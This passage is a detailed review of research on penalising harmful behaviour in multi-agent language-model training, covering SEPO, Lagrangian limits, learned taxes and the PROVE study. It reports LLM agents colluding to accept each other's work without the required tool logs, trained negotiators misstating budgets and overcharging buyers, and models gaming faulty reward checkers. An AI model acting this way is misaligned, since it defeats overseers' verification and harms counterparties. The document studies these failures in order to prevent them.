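Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0 to 4. The trained buyer's rating fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. Only one model gave these ratings, but the prices are independent evidence of harm. The model trained in both roles kept its messages bland while making offers past the other side's limit. Two copies of that model closed fewer deals than untrained models, which reduced the combined gain by up to 14% of what was available.

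A penalty for breakdowns could discourage those failed talks, but it would not protect the buyers who paid too much, since those sales went through. Penalizing the seller for everything the buyer loses would be too broad. A higher price takes from the buyer exactly what it gives the seller, so the seller would have no reason to prefer one price over another, as under a reward for total payoff. A narrower penalty could cover only the buyer's losses from paying above their limit. Suppose rice costs the seller $1 and is worth $2 to the buyer. At a price of $2.30, the seller earns $1.30 and the buyer loses $0.30. After a $0.30 penalty, the seller keeps $1, the same as at a price of $2, so it gains nothing by charging more than $2. Calculating this penalty requires the buyer's true limit, which is easy to know only in a simulation.

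In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) give the most detailed accounts of gains and losses. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the seller's own result, minus small penalties for formatting errors and long negotiations, with −0.3 if there was no deal. The no-deal penalty depends on how each rollout ended, so it doesn't cancel as SEPO's shared penalty does.

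In testing, the sellers negotiated against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which had been a training opponent. The table shows the change from the untrained model in negotiations that both the trained and untrained versions completed. Each side's result runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
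|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion parameters | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 4.5 billion parameters | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 31 billion parameters | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion parameters | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

With the standard learning rate, 93% of the largest model's gain came from buyers' losses, and the combined change for buyer and seller was too small to distinguish from zero. With the tripled rate, about half came from buyers' losses and the rest from better contracts. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and chose this breakdown after seeing the results, so the effect of the learning rate may not replicate. The results do show that similar gains for the seller can come with quite different losses for the buyer, a difference that can't be seen in the seller's reward or the deal rate.

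The effect of a warm-start also depends on its examples. SEPO's examples taught Gemma to concede. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 on example negotiations. Its share of the gain roughly doubled, but it closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reduced Qwen3's share somewhat, the reverse of what happened to Gemma.

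Much of this research treats generosity as a defect. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which one seller negotiates with several buyers at once, describes models' polite concessions as a financial liability. That is reasonable from the seller's side, but a reward based only on the seller's profit does not teach the model to distinguish an unnecessary concession from fair treatment.

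### Fairness terms and learned taxes

Hughes and colleagues used an inequity-averse reward, which penalises an agent for getting less than others (weighted by α) or more than others (weighted by β). An agent offered 3 units when the other side gets 7 values the deal at 3 − 4α, so it refuses if α is above 0.75. SEPO's weight of 3 on e has much the same effect as an α of 3.

The β term would also restrain the agent when it has the stronger position. If an opponent would accept 2 of 10 units, the agent would value keeping the other 8 at 8 − 6β. It would prefer an equal split, worth 5, whenever β is above 0.5.

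In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, a few agents that disliked being behind were enough to sustain cooperation through punishment. Dislike of being ahead worked without punishment, but only if enough agents shared it. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed its effect on the reward, which is a reason to attach a penalty to the move that caused the harm instead of spreading it over a whole episode.

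Inequity aversion differs from a penalty for harm because it penalises an agent for being ahead even if its gain harmed nobody. It also leaves out outsiders' payoffs unless the developers include them.

Another approach is to learn the charge. In *LOPT* (2023), a central agent called the Tax Planner learns a tax or allowance for each of the other agents, so that each agent's reward reflects its effect on everyone's welfare. A learned charge can vary with the situation, whereas SEPO gives x the same weight, 1.8, in games where x measures quite different things. But the planner needs information about all the agents and the power to change their rewards, which a developer has in a simulation but usually not when its agent trades with another company's.

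The best-known learned tax, the AI Economist, is an income tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that simulated workers learn to maximise their after-tax income while a planner learns the tax rates that maximise a measure of social welfare. In an economy simple enough to have a known optimum, the planner found it almost exactly. In a more complex one, where four agents gathered materials, traded and built, its taxes reportedly raised total welfare by 8% over a standard formula fitted to the same economy. The more skilled agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. A language model could likewise respond to an external-cost penalty by moving the harm where the penalty does not measure it.

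The people who suffer a harm can also bargain with whoever causes it. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) studies this alternative, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, for agents that are still learning. In the village, the residents could pay the company between 3 and 4 to cancel the third lorry, and both sides would gain. Bargaining works only if the people harmed can take part, and the consumers in SEPO's opening illustration can't.

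### Shared resources

A shared fishery would be a better test of x than SEPO's present games. Suppose five agents share a fishery equally, and each fish left in the water becomes two by the next month. An agent that takes one extra fish gains 1 now and removes 2 from next month's catch. Its share of that loss is only 0.4, so it comes out 0.6 ahead, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. A charge of 1.6 would make the extra fish unprofitable. The harm still falls on other players, but they include some who had no part in the agent's decision, and the software can measure the harm from the stock of fish.

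Language models already play a game of this kind, called GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the models decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results, for up to 12 months or until the fish run out. Few models sustained the resource in the original experiments. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing. A charge would help such a model only if it reflected the future loss and applied at the time of the catch.

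Rules can also restrain fishing without any change to the models' rewards. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforced the result. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of groups with no deaths by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five, since no fishing limit could have kept everyone alive.

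## How large a penalty must be

In the fishery, an extra fish leaves the agent 0.6 points ahead and costs the others 1.6, but any charge above 0.6 would be enough to stop the agent. In general, a penalty makes a less harmful policy the better choice only if

λ > payoff given up / penalty avoided,

where the penalty avoided is the fall in the penalised quantity before multiplying by λ. For the extra fish, the break-even weight is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. A smaller weight lowers the agent's score but doesn't change what it should do. A larger one has no further effect on this choice.

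### SEPO's weights

Arumugam and colleagues chose these weights. The last column follows from their scaling formula and the largest payoff that each game's rules allow.

| Game | Exploitability, λe | Collusion, λc | External cost, λx | Payoff scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Auction | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Negotiation, ten units | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
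| Negotiation, GTBench | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.075 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

SEPO multiplies each game's payoffs by a constant that makes the largest payoff 3, then subtracts the penalties. Arumugam and colleagues say this makes the penalty weights transferable between games, although they use different weights in different games.

Whether a weight is large enough can depend on which quantities SEPO scales. In the prisoner's dilemma, a λx of 1.8 is too small to deter betrayal if SEPO scales both the agent's gain of 2 points and the external cost of 1, because the break-even weight is then 2. If SEPO scales only the gain, the break-even weight falls to 1.2, so 1.8 is large enough. The paper doesn't specify which scaling is correct.

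In negotiation, x is a rate, so there are no points to scale. Under the formula, the penalty for one failed round equals 5.4 points in the ten-unit game and 24 points in the GTBench game, where an even split is worth about 12.5 points on average.

It is also unclear how Arumugam and colleagues chose the weights. They write in the introduction that the weights are tuned for each game, but in the reproducibility statement they report "No hyperparameter search" and write that the values follow the defaults of *DeepSeekMath*. Those defaults can't include these weights, because *DeepSeekMath* had no penalties for exploitability, collusion or external cost. The statement may cover only settings such as the clipping range. Arumugam and colleagues report no results for other weights.

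In negotiation, λc is also lower in evaluation than in training, at 1 instead of 2. Training should therefore discourage a policy that gains 1.5 scaled points by adding 1 to c, even though adopting that policy would raise the safety score.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

To choose a weight, a developer has to know how much the agent could gain by causing harm, which is hard to know before training. The alternative is to set a limit on the harm and let training find the weight. This is Lagrangian training, and its adjustable weight is a multiplier. With h for the measured harm and d for the limit, the agent learns to maximise

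u − λ·(h − d),

and after each batch of games the multiplier changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(h − d)),

where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose an agent gains 2 points from each betrayal, and the developer wants it to betray cooperators in at most 5% of rounds. The multiplier λ starts at 1.5, and η is 2. If the agent betrays in 20% of rounds in the next batch, λ rises by 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.3, to 1.8. The penalty is still smaller than the gain, so the agent may betray just as often in the following batch, which would raise λ to 2.1. The penalty would then exceed the gain, and training would start to discourage betrayal. If the rate then fell to 2%, λ would drop slightly, to 2.04. The developer doesn't need to calculate the break-even weight of 2 in advance.

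*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model trained to be helpful within a limit on harmfulness. Training started from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2 and continued for 20 steps with a multiplier, which rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell afterwards. Looser limits produced models that were both more helpful and more harmful.

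Developers can also use the final multiplier to check whether the penalty was large enough. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives an agent a separate multiplier for each spending budget. Once training settles, a positive multiplier below its maximum means that the agent overspends exactly as often as the limit allows. A multiplier of zero means that the agent stays within the limit without a penalty. If a multiplier has reached its maximum, the agent may still overspend more often than the limit allows.

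Developers cap the multiplier because it can otherwise grow until the agent ignores its task. As another safeguard, Girgis and colleagues make the weights on the reward and all the penalties add up to 1, so a penalty can dominate training when necessary but can't grow without bound. Their costs record only whether a rollout broke a rule, so each limit is an understandable rate, such as 1% of rollouts.

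For SEPO, a sensible limit on e in the prisoner's dilemma would be 0.625, the amount tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector. But if the penalty cancels out of GRPO's updates, the multiplier would rise to its maximum without changing the agent's behaviour. A limit also can't correct a bad measure of harm. For example, a negotiator can keep e at zero by refusing every unequal deal.

### When several agents learn at once

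Multipliers have good theoretical support when only one agent is learning. In that case strong duality holds, which means that the best score within the limit equals the score from finding the best policy for each λ and then choosing the λ that makes this score lowest. This theory is relevant to SEPO, whose opponents are fixed scripts. In self-play or a market, several agents learn at once, and *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that strong duality can then fail.

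In their example, two agents share a reward, and the average harm must not exceed 0.5. The table gives the reward and harm for each pair of moves.

| | Other agent picks A | Other agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A | Reward 3, harm 0 | Reward 2, harm 0 |
| Picks B | Reward 2, harm 0 | Reward 4, harm 1 |

If each agent randomises separately, they do best by picking B about 71% of the time. Both then pick B in half of the rounds, which just meets the limit, and their average reward is 3.09.

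No multiplier leads the agents to this mixed policy. They do best by always picking B when the multiplier is below 1 and by always picking A when it is above 1. At 1, always picking A and always picking B each score 3 after the penalty, while the mixed policy scores 3.09 − 0.5 = 2.59. The multiplier settles at 1, where always picking B counts as a solution even though it causes twice the permitted harm. Agents that could follow a shared coin flip would avoid this problem by both picking A half the time and both picking B otherwise, for an average reward of 3.5.

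Alatur and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each step, every agent looks for a better policy that would still meet the limit if the others stayed the same, and only the agent with the most to gain changes its policy. In the games they study, this leads to a Nash equilibrium within the limit, or as close to one as the developer chooses. However, taking turns requires coordination. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) lets agents learn independently. At every update, they solve a slightly different problem around their current policies, and the paper proves that this keeps them within the limit.

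Multipliers have guarantees in some games with several learners. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum games in which two opponents share a limit, such as a common budget. Either player can cause a violation, so the designer must decide whom to penalize. Ding and colleagues apply the same multiplier to both.

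Under the proven bound, the total violation grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total is about ten times as large, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls to about a tenth. Because the bound covers only the total, the agents may still exceed the limit often while learning, and episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it. The proof requires small games with finitely many situations, at least one pair of policies that stays comfortably within the limit, and a measure of harm that doesn't change adversarially.

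In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) train neural networks with a capped multiplier for each cost and update the agents in turn. They give an approximate bound on the worst violation, but all their agents share one reward. None of these results covers language models that each pursue their own payoff in negotiation or pricing.

### A penalty that has to grow with competence

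A fixed penalty weight can also become too small as agents get better at their work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) analyses this in a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records. The agents then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept work only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls.

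In the main version, agents cannot accept work without breaking the rule, because a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode. After each episode, agents learn whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work, and they earn 10 points for each verdict that did. Since the other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time, accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while always rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 1.3.

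Both agents remember earlier episodes and write themselves a private note after each one. They follow the rule at first, learn that their rejections were "wrong", and gradually begin to accept without the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues count an episode as collusion when both agents do this. Their definition is looser than the one used for cartels, since neither agent has to punish the other for rejecting.

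An obvious remedy is to penalise accepting bad work. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct, and suppose the rewards are as follows:

| Verdict without the log | Work is correct | Work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −1 − λ |
| Reject | −1 | +1 |

Accepting earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns 1 − 2p. Without the penalty, an agent that rejects gives up

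[p − (1 − p)] − (1 − 2p) = 4p − 2.

In return, it avoids the penalty with probability 1 − p. The break-even weight is therefore

λ* = (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| How often the other agent is right | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty must be larger when the other agent is right more often, because rejecting its work then gives up more reward and accepting it causes harm less often. A penalty weight of 12 is just enough when the other agent is right 87% of the time, but too small when it is right more than 87.5% of the time. Success rates vary between tasks and can change during training, so a developer can't rely on a weight that worked once.

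GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose it compares one rollout that accepted with one that rejected, and their errors are independent. With p at 0.87, the acceptance has the higher reward in 76% of cases and the lower reward in 13%. The size of the reward gap has no effect in a group of two, so training favours acceptance on average no matter how large λ is. The break-even weight matters only in groups large enough to preserve the size of the rare penalties.

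A multiplier would at least rise as the agents improved, but an agent could still meet the limit without checking any work. Suppose the limit allows agents to accept bad work in 1% of verdicts. Once the other agent is right 99% of the time, an agent can meet this limit by accepting everything. The developer has to limit unsupported acceptances instead, which requires knowing whether the evidence arrived.

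### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE puts that information directly into the training reward:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point for every value of p. There is no payoff to give up, so no break-even weight needs to be estimated. Rejecting everything is still not the best policy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it. The agents still receive the original, misleading feedback while they play, and only the reward that updates their weights changes.

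A program checks whether the log arrived, so no language model has to judge the evidence. The program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear exactly in the other agent's messages.

PROVE then gives each model call the reward for the outcome it influences:

- A verdict receives its own reward from the table.
- A message receives the average reward of both agents' verdicts.
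- A private note receives the reward of the agent's verdict in the next episode.
- Calls that work on the agent's own task receive +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

GRPO compares each verdict with the corresponding verdicts in three other rollouts of the same tasks. Suppose all four rollouts accept without the log in episode 3, and one also does so in episode 2. Scoring whole rollouts would reinforce everything in the other three, including their unsupported acceptances in episode 3. Comparing individual verdicts penalises the acceptance in episode 2 and reinforces the other three rollouts' rejections there, but it has no effect on the acceptances in episode 3 because all four rollouts made the same mistake. Training therefore depends on the model still following the rule some of the time.

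### What training changed

Luo, Fu and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They included a version of the game in which agents could send the complete log. They tested the adapter on ten new task sequences, at the original length of ten episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with collusion | 65.0% | 1.0% |
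| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Interactions with any collusion | 100% | 10% |
| Collusion in episodes 7 to 10 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Own tasks solved, both versions of the game | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first four rows cover the version in which the log can't get through. The change in task success was not detectable, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss is possible. The fall in collusion is far too large to be due to the choice of tasks. But these intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and the paper reports only one full run.

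The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they relaxed the rule less often in response. Before training, agents relaxed the rule in 78% of the notes they wrote after such feedback, and in 72% of those cases they accepted without the log in their next verdict. After training, the figures were 32% and 9%.

When agents could send the log, the trained model accepted the work about 92% of the time after receiving the log, the same as before. But in a third of all its verdicts in this version, it still accepted work without a log that passed the check, down from 47.5%. This is partly because the check is strict. In 36% of these acceptances, the model had received the complete log with different formatting, and in another 27% it had received at least nine tenths of the log. In the rest, it relied on much less.

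Ten models with no training in the game colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes, which fits the argument that better agents have a stronger incentive to accept blindly. But Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in only 14%, so the incentive doesn't determine whether a model colludes. Because none of the ten models was trained in the game, comparing them with PROVE doesn't show that it is better than other training methods.

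One ablation tested the reward for solving the agent's own task. After four updates, Luo, Fu and colleagues compared versions with and without it in six-episode games:

| | Collusion | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| PROVE | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| PROVE without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |

The same weights perform the tasks and review the results, so training only the reviewing made the model worse at the tasks. When training also included the task reward, the model kept its skill and colluded less. Luo, Fu and colleagues did not train a model with a fixed penalty on bad outcomes, so the evidence that such a penalty fails is a mathematical result about incentives. They also did not train a model with the evidence reward and a single score per rollout, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the evidence reward from that of turn-by-turn credit.

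The behaviour carried over to small changes in the game. With a reworded rule, collusion fell from 51.7% in the untrained model to zero in the trained one. With messages of half the usual length it fell from 40.0% to zero, and with messages of twice the length from 51.7% to 1.7%.

A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts while its partner did so in 69%. This matters outside the laboratory, where the other agent may belong to someone else. The partner's high rate also shows that the trained agent doesn't teach it to follow the rule.

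### Where a checkable rule exists

All these tests use the same basic rule, with two agents at a time. Luo, Fu and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on one rule would follow others, and whether the method works in large groups of agents. They expect the method to suit any decision where a rule specifies the required evidence and agents can't manipulate the check on that evidence. Examples include approving code only after its tests pass and accepting an analysis only after receiving the data. The check might need signed records of tool use or a log that agents can add to but not edit.

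The prisoner's dilemma allows a similar rule, because software can detect whether an agent defected after its partner cooperated. Tennant and colleagues set the penalty for this move at three times what the agent gained from it in the current round, well above break-even.

Bargaining has few rules that software can check. Software could compare a buyer's stated spending limit with its real budget. That check would catch the false claim about a $30 offer made by the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained. But no document can prove that a demand for 7 of 10 units is fair.

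Pricing is harder still. Software could test whether an agent reacts to a rival's price cut, but a ban on such reactions would also forbid something ordinary competitors do. The ban would also miss some harmful agents, since those that Tran and Yu trained against a tit-for-tat rival kept prices high without reacting. A rule that allowed only prices near the competitive level would require an estimate of that level, which depends on costs and demand. Developers of pricing agents therefore still have to estimate the harm and choose a weight or a limit for it.

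## Whether the gains come from the penalties

Choosing a good weight matters only if the penalty changes what the agent learns. SEPO's scores often improve between the warm-start and the reported checkpoint, but the penalties are only one part of the reinforcement learning in between. The model also practises the game, earns payoffs against scripted opponents and drifts away from its reference model. Arumugam and colleagues report no model trained on payoff alone or with a single penalty removed.

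The paper nevertheless concludes that SEPO takes both models to "equilibria unreachable by reward-only RL", and that payoff-only methods can gain more over their opponents but leave the agent easier to exploit. Supporting either claim requires a payoff-only run. The paper lists missing baselines as a limitation, but the ones it proposes adding are GPT-4 and LLaMA-scale models. Those comparisons would show how good SEPO's small models are but wouldn't explain why they improved.

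### Gains from random rewards

Experiments on mathematics problems show that before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, describes one in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains how a GRPO run with random rewards works. A fair coin flip gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 produce advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, just as they would if a program had checked the answers, but the signs depend only on the coin.

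Researchers disagree about why random rewards can help. One explanation is that clipping could make random updates favour words that the model already preferred. With SEPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but the lower limit of 0.72 can stop a decrease. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to matter. Another explanation is memorisation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown 60% of the text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which the gains were inconsistent.

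Nobody has shown the same effect in strategic games. But SEPO uses the same kind of clipping, and its largest improvement in the prisoner's dilemma was in a Qwen model, so an improvement after reinforcement learning can't simply be credited to the reward.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the penalties, every run should start from the same warm-started model and use the same opponents, number of steps and drift penalty, so that only the other penalties differ.

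| Run | Penalties in the reward | What a comparison with the full version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | All three | |
| Payoff only | None | The combined effect of the penalties |
| One removed (three runs) | Two of the three | What each penalty adds to the other two |
| Shuffled | All three, exchanged at random within each group | Whether it matters which rollout receives which penalty |

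The shuffled run is a control in which the penalties keep their size and spread, and so add similar noise to the updates, but no longer depend on the agent's moves.

Removing one penalty at a time would not be enough, because the penalties can oppose each other. In negotiation, e pushes the agent towards refusing Hardball's demand, while x pushes it towards accepting. Removing either could change the agent's behaviour a great deal, while removing both might change it very little.

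If the software followed the printed formulas, in which the penalties cancel, all these runs would produce almost the same model given the same random numbers. Payoff-only runs would need little compute. The six reinforcement-learning runs that Arumugam and colleagues list took 84 GPU-hours in total, and payoff-only versions would take less because they need no auxiliary games.

Other studies of penalties and added training terms include such controls. Tennant and colleagues kept the penalty for illegal moves the same in every run and changed only the rest of the reward. The betrayal penalty is therefore the likely cause of the difference between models trained on payoff with that penalty and models trained on payoff without it. They also repeated their main experiments with opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment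 term as a similar control, with three runs per game.

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) tests one penalty at weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and a fitted value of 1.118. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option, and the penalty applies when a risky choice leaves the partner with a low payoff. The zero weight is the selfish baseline, and comparing the other weights can show whether a stronger penalty has a stronger effect.

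### Recomputing the safety scores

The safety score has problems of its own. Arumugam and colleagues publish the payoff, e, the external cost and the weights, so readers can recalculate the score without the collusion term. For Gemma in the auction after SEPO, this gives

0.750 − 1.2 × 0.021 − 1.8 × 0.208 = 0.350,

but the published score is −0.900, which leaves 1.25 points unexplained. The next table gives this remainder for three games. These figures are not in the paper. Negotiation is missing because its scores also depend on how SEPO rescaled the payoffs.

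| Game and model | Original | Warm-start | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen 3.5 | 2.49 | 1.67 | 0.76 |
| Auction, Gemma 4 | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Auction, Qwen 3.5 | 2.44 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Kuhn Poker, Gemma 4 (final) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Kuhn Poker, Qwen 3.5 (step 75) | 2.66 | 2.51 | 1.44 |

As described, the unreported collusion term is too small to explain eight of the twelve remainders in the prisoner's dilemma and the auction. Arumugam and colleagues define c as a rate and give it a weight of 1, so the term can't exceed 1, but those eight remainders do. They may have measured c in points instead, used a larger weight than they state, or included another term.

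In Kuhn Poker, the weight on collusion is zero but the remainders are still between 0.63 and 2.66, which makes another term more likely. Drift can't explain all of them, since the original models haven't drifted. The negative scores in the paper's text for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma don't fit the formula either. With the text's e and the table's payoffs and external costs, the formula gives about +0.96 for the original model and +0.94 for the warm-started one.

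If we drop the remainder, five of the six rows still rank the three stages in the same order. The exception is Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, where SEPO's published lead of 0.011 over the original model disappears. The size of the improvement is much less certain. In the auction, Qwen's published score rose by 1.66 from the original model to SEPO, but only 0.37 of that comes from the visible columns.

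### The training objective as a measure of safety

SEPO is supposed to maximise this score, so even a correctly calculated score would not be independent evidence of safety. A rise shows that the optimisation worked, or that someone chose a checkpoint with a high score, but not that the objective measures the right thing.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example of a checker's score differing from a model's accuracy. It used GRPO to train a model with a faulty checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs.

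SEPO's score has a similar weakness, as the refusals in negotiation showed. It also counts payoff as part of safety. In Kuhn Poker, Gemma's e stayed at zero throughout reinforcement learning, so by the formula all of its improvement in the score during that stage came from winning more chips, which may reflect better play but isn't evidence of greater safety.

An independent test needs a measure that was not used in training or to choose the checkpoint. In its main experiments, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* rewards the model for intermediate skills, such as identifying other players' hidden roles, and uses the share of games it wins as a separate check on whether those skills help. For SEPO, suitable checks would include exact exploitability in Kuhn Poker and the seller's revenue in the auction. Arumugam and colleagues' robustness metric,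 the payoff against unfamiliar opponents, could also have helped if they had reported it.

### Seeds, checkpoints and settings

Arumugam and colleagues report one random seed for sampling games and one for generating text. Their standard errors, typically 0.02 to 0.05 for e, measure variation between evaluation games but not between training runs, which can be much larger. If a quarter of runs fail, as they did in the item games of Piche and colleagues, a researcher who trains only once has a 25% chance of seeing a failure. The chance of seeing at least one rises to 58% with three runs and 90% with eight.

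The choice of checkpoint can also make a method look better than it is. The reported results for Gemma come from step 25 in the prisoner's dilemma, step 75 in the auction and the end of training in Kuhn Poker. If four checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation too high. This doesn't inflate the results for the original and warm-started models because each has only one score.

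An appendix gives all four checkpoints for Qwen in the GTBench negotiation, where the warm-started model scored −2.23:

| Step | 25 | 50 | 75 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.97 | −2.63 | −2.06 | −2.56 |

The best checkpoint scores 0.26 above the warm-start and the worst scores 0.40 below it. The average is −2.31, slightly below the warm-start. Choosing the best checkpoint and reporting its score on the same games therefore biases the result upward. To avoid this, developers can choose the checkpoint with one set of games and report its results on another, preferably with different opponents.

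Arumugam and colleagues also chose which model to show in which negotiation game. They explain that the original Gemma already countered its opponents well in the ten-unit game, which left nothing to improve. Qwen had trouble with the GTBench format because it often wrote more than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and put its demand somewhere in the middle. They tried a longer limit, a different stopping rule and a different sampling temperature, without success. These are plausible reasons, and the appendix does report the pairings they left out. But they chose the pairings after seeing how the models performed, so the main table overstates SEPO's performance in negotiation. In their summary of all ten pairings of model and game, e is lower than the original model's in five, unchanged in one and higher in four.

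The main text and the appendix differ on more than the number of rollouts, which would make the study hard to repeat. The weight of the drift penalty is 0.01 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. This tenfold difference matters because Arumugam and colleagues blame drift for Qwen's collapse in Kuhn Poker. A GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough according to the main text, but reinforcement learning used 30 to 35 GB according to the appendix.

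The limit on reply length is also puzzling, because evaluation allowed 256 new tokens but Gemma needed about 200 to 400 to reach its move in the GTBench game. If both figures are right, some replies ended before the model gave its move, and the software had to obtain one another way. The reported results would partly reflect that procedure.

### The authors' explanations and limitations

Arumugam and colleagues argue that SEPO works when a game has an equilibrium that the model can learn and when the original model doesn't already play close to it. They use the first condition to explain the auction results and the second to explain Gemma's results in the ten-unit game. But the auction does have equilibria, as the earlier calculations show, and both models' safety scores improved there. The conditions may still be useful, but testing them would require predicting results in games other than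 the ones that suggested them.

They also argue that the warm-start makes models too accommodating in every game and that SEPO corrects this. Their summary table supports this mainly for negotiation. The warm-start raised e in all four negotiation pairings and for Qwen in the auction, but lowered it in four other pairings and left it unchanged in one. For Qwen in the prisoner's dilemma, imitation and reinforcement learning both reduced e, so reinforcement learning was not correcting an increase caused by imitation.

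Besides the missing baselines and the sensitivity to checkpoints, Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that all their games have two players and a limited set of moves. With more players, c would have to account for coalitions, and free-text negotiation would make both c and x harder to estimate. They also warn that the scripted adversaries may not represent the people an agent would meet in a real market, and recommend tests with human participants before any deployment.

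As of early October 2026, SEPO appears to have no published replication, independent evaluation or revised version. The paper refers to its future acceptance and a camera-ready version, so it had probably not completed peer review when it appeared in May. A replication could start with Qwen in the prisoner's dilemma, where the reported e fell the most. Gemma's training run for that game took only six GPU-hours, so several payoff-only and full runs of a similarly sized model should take little compute.
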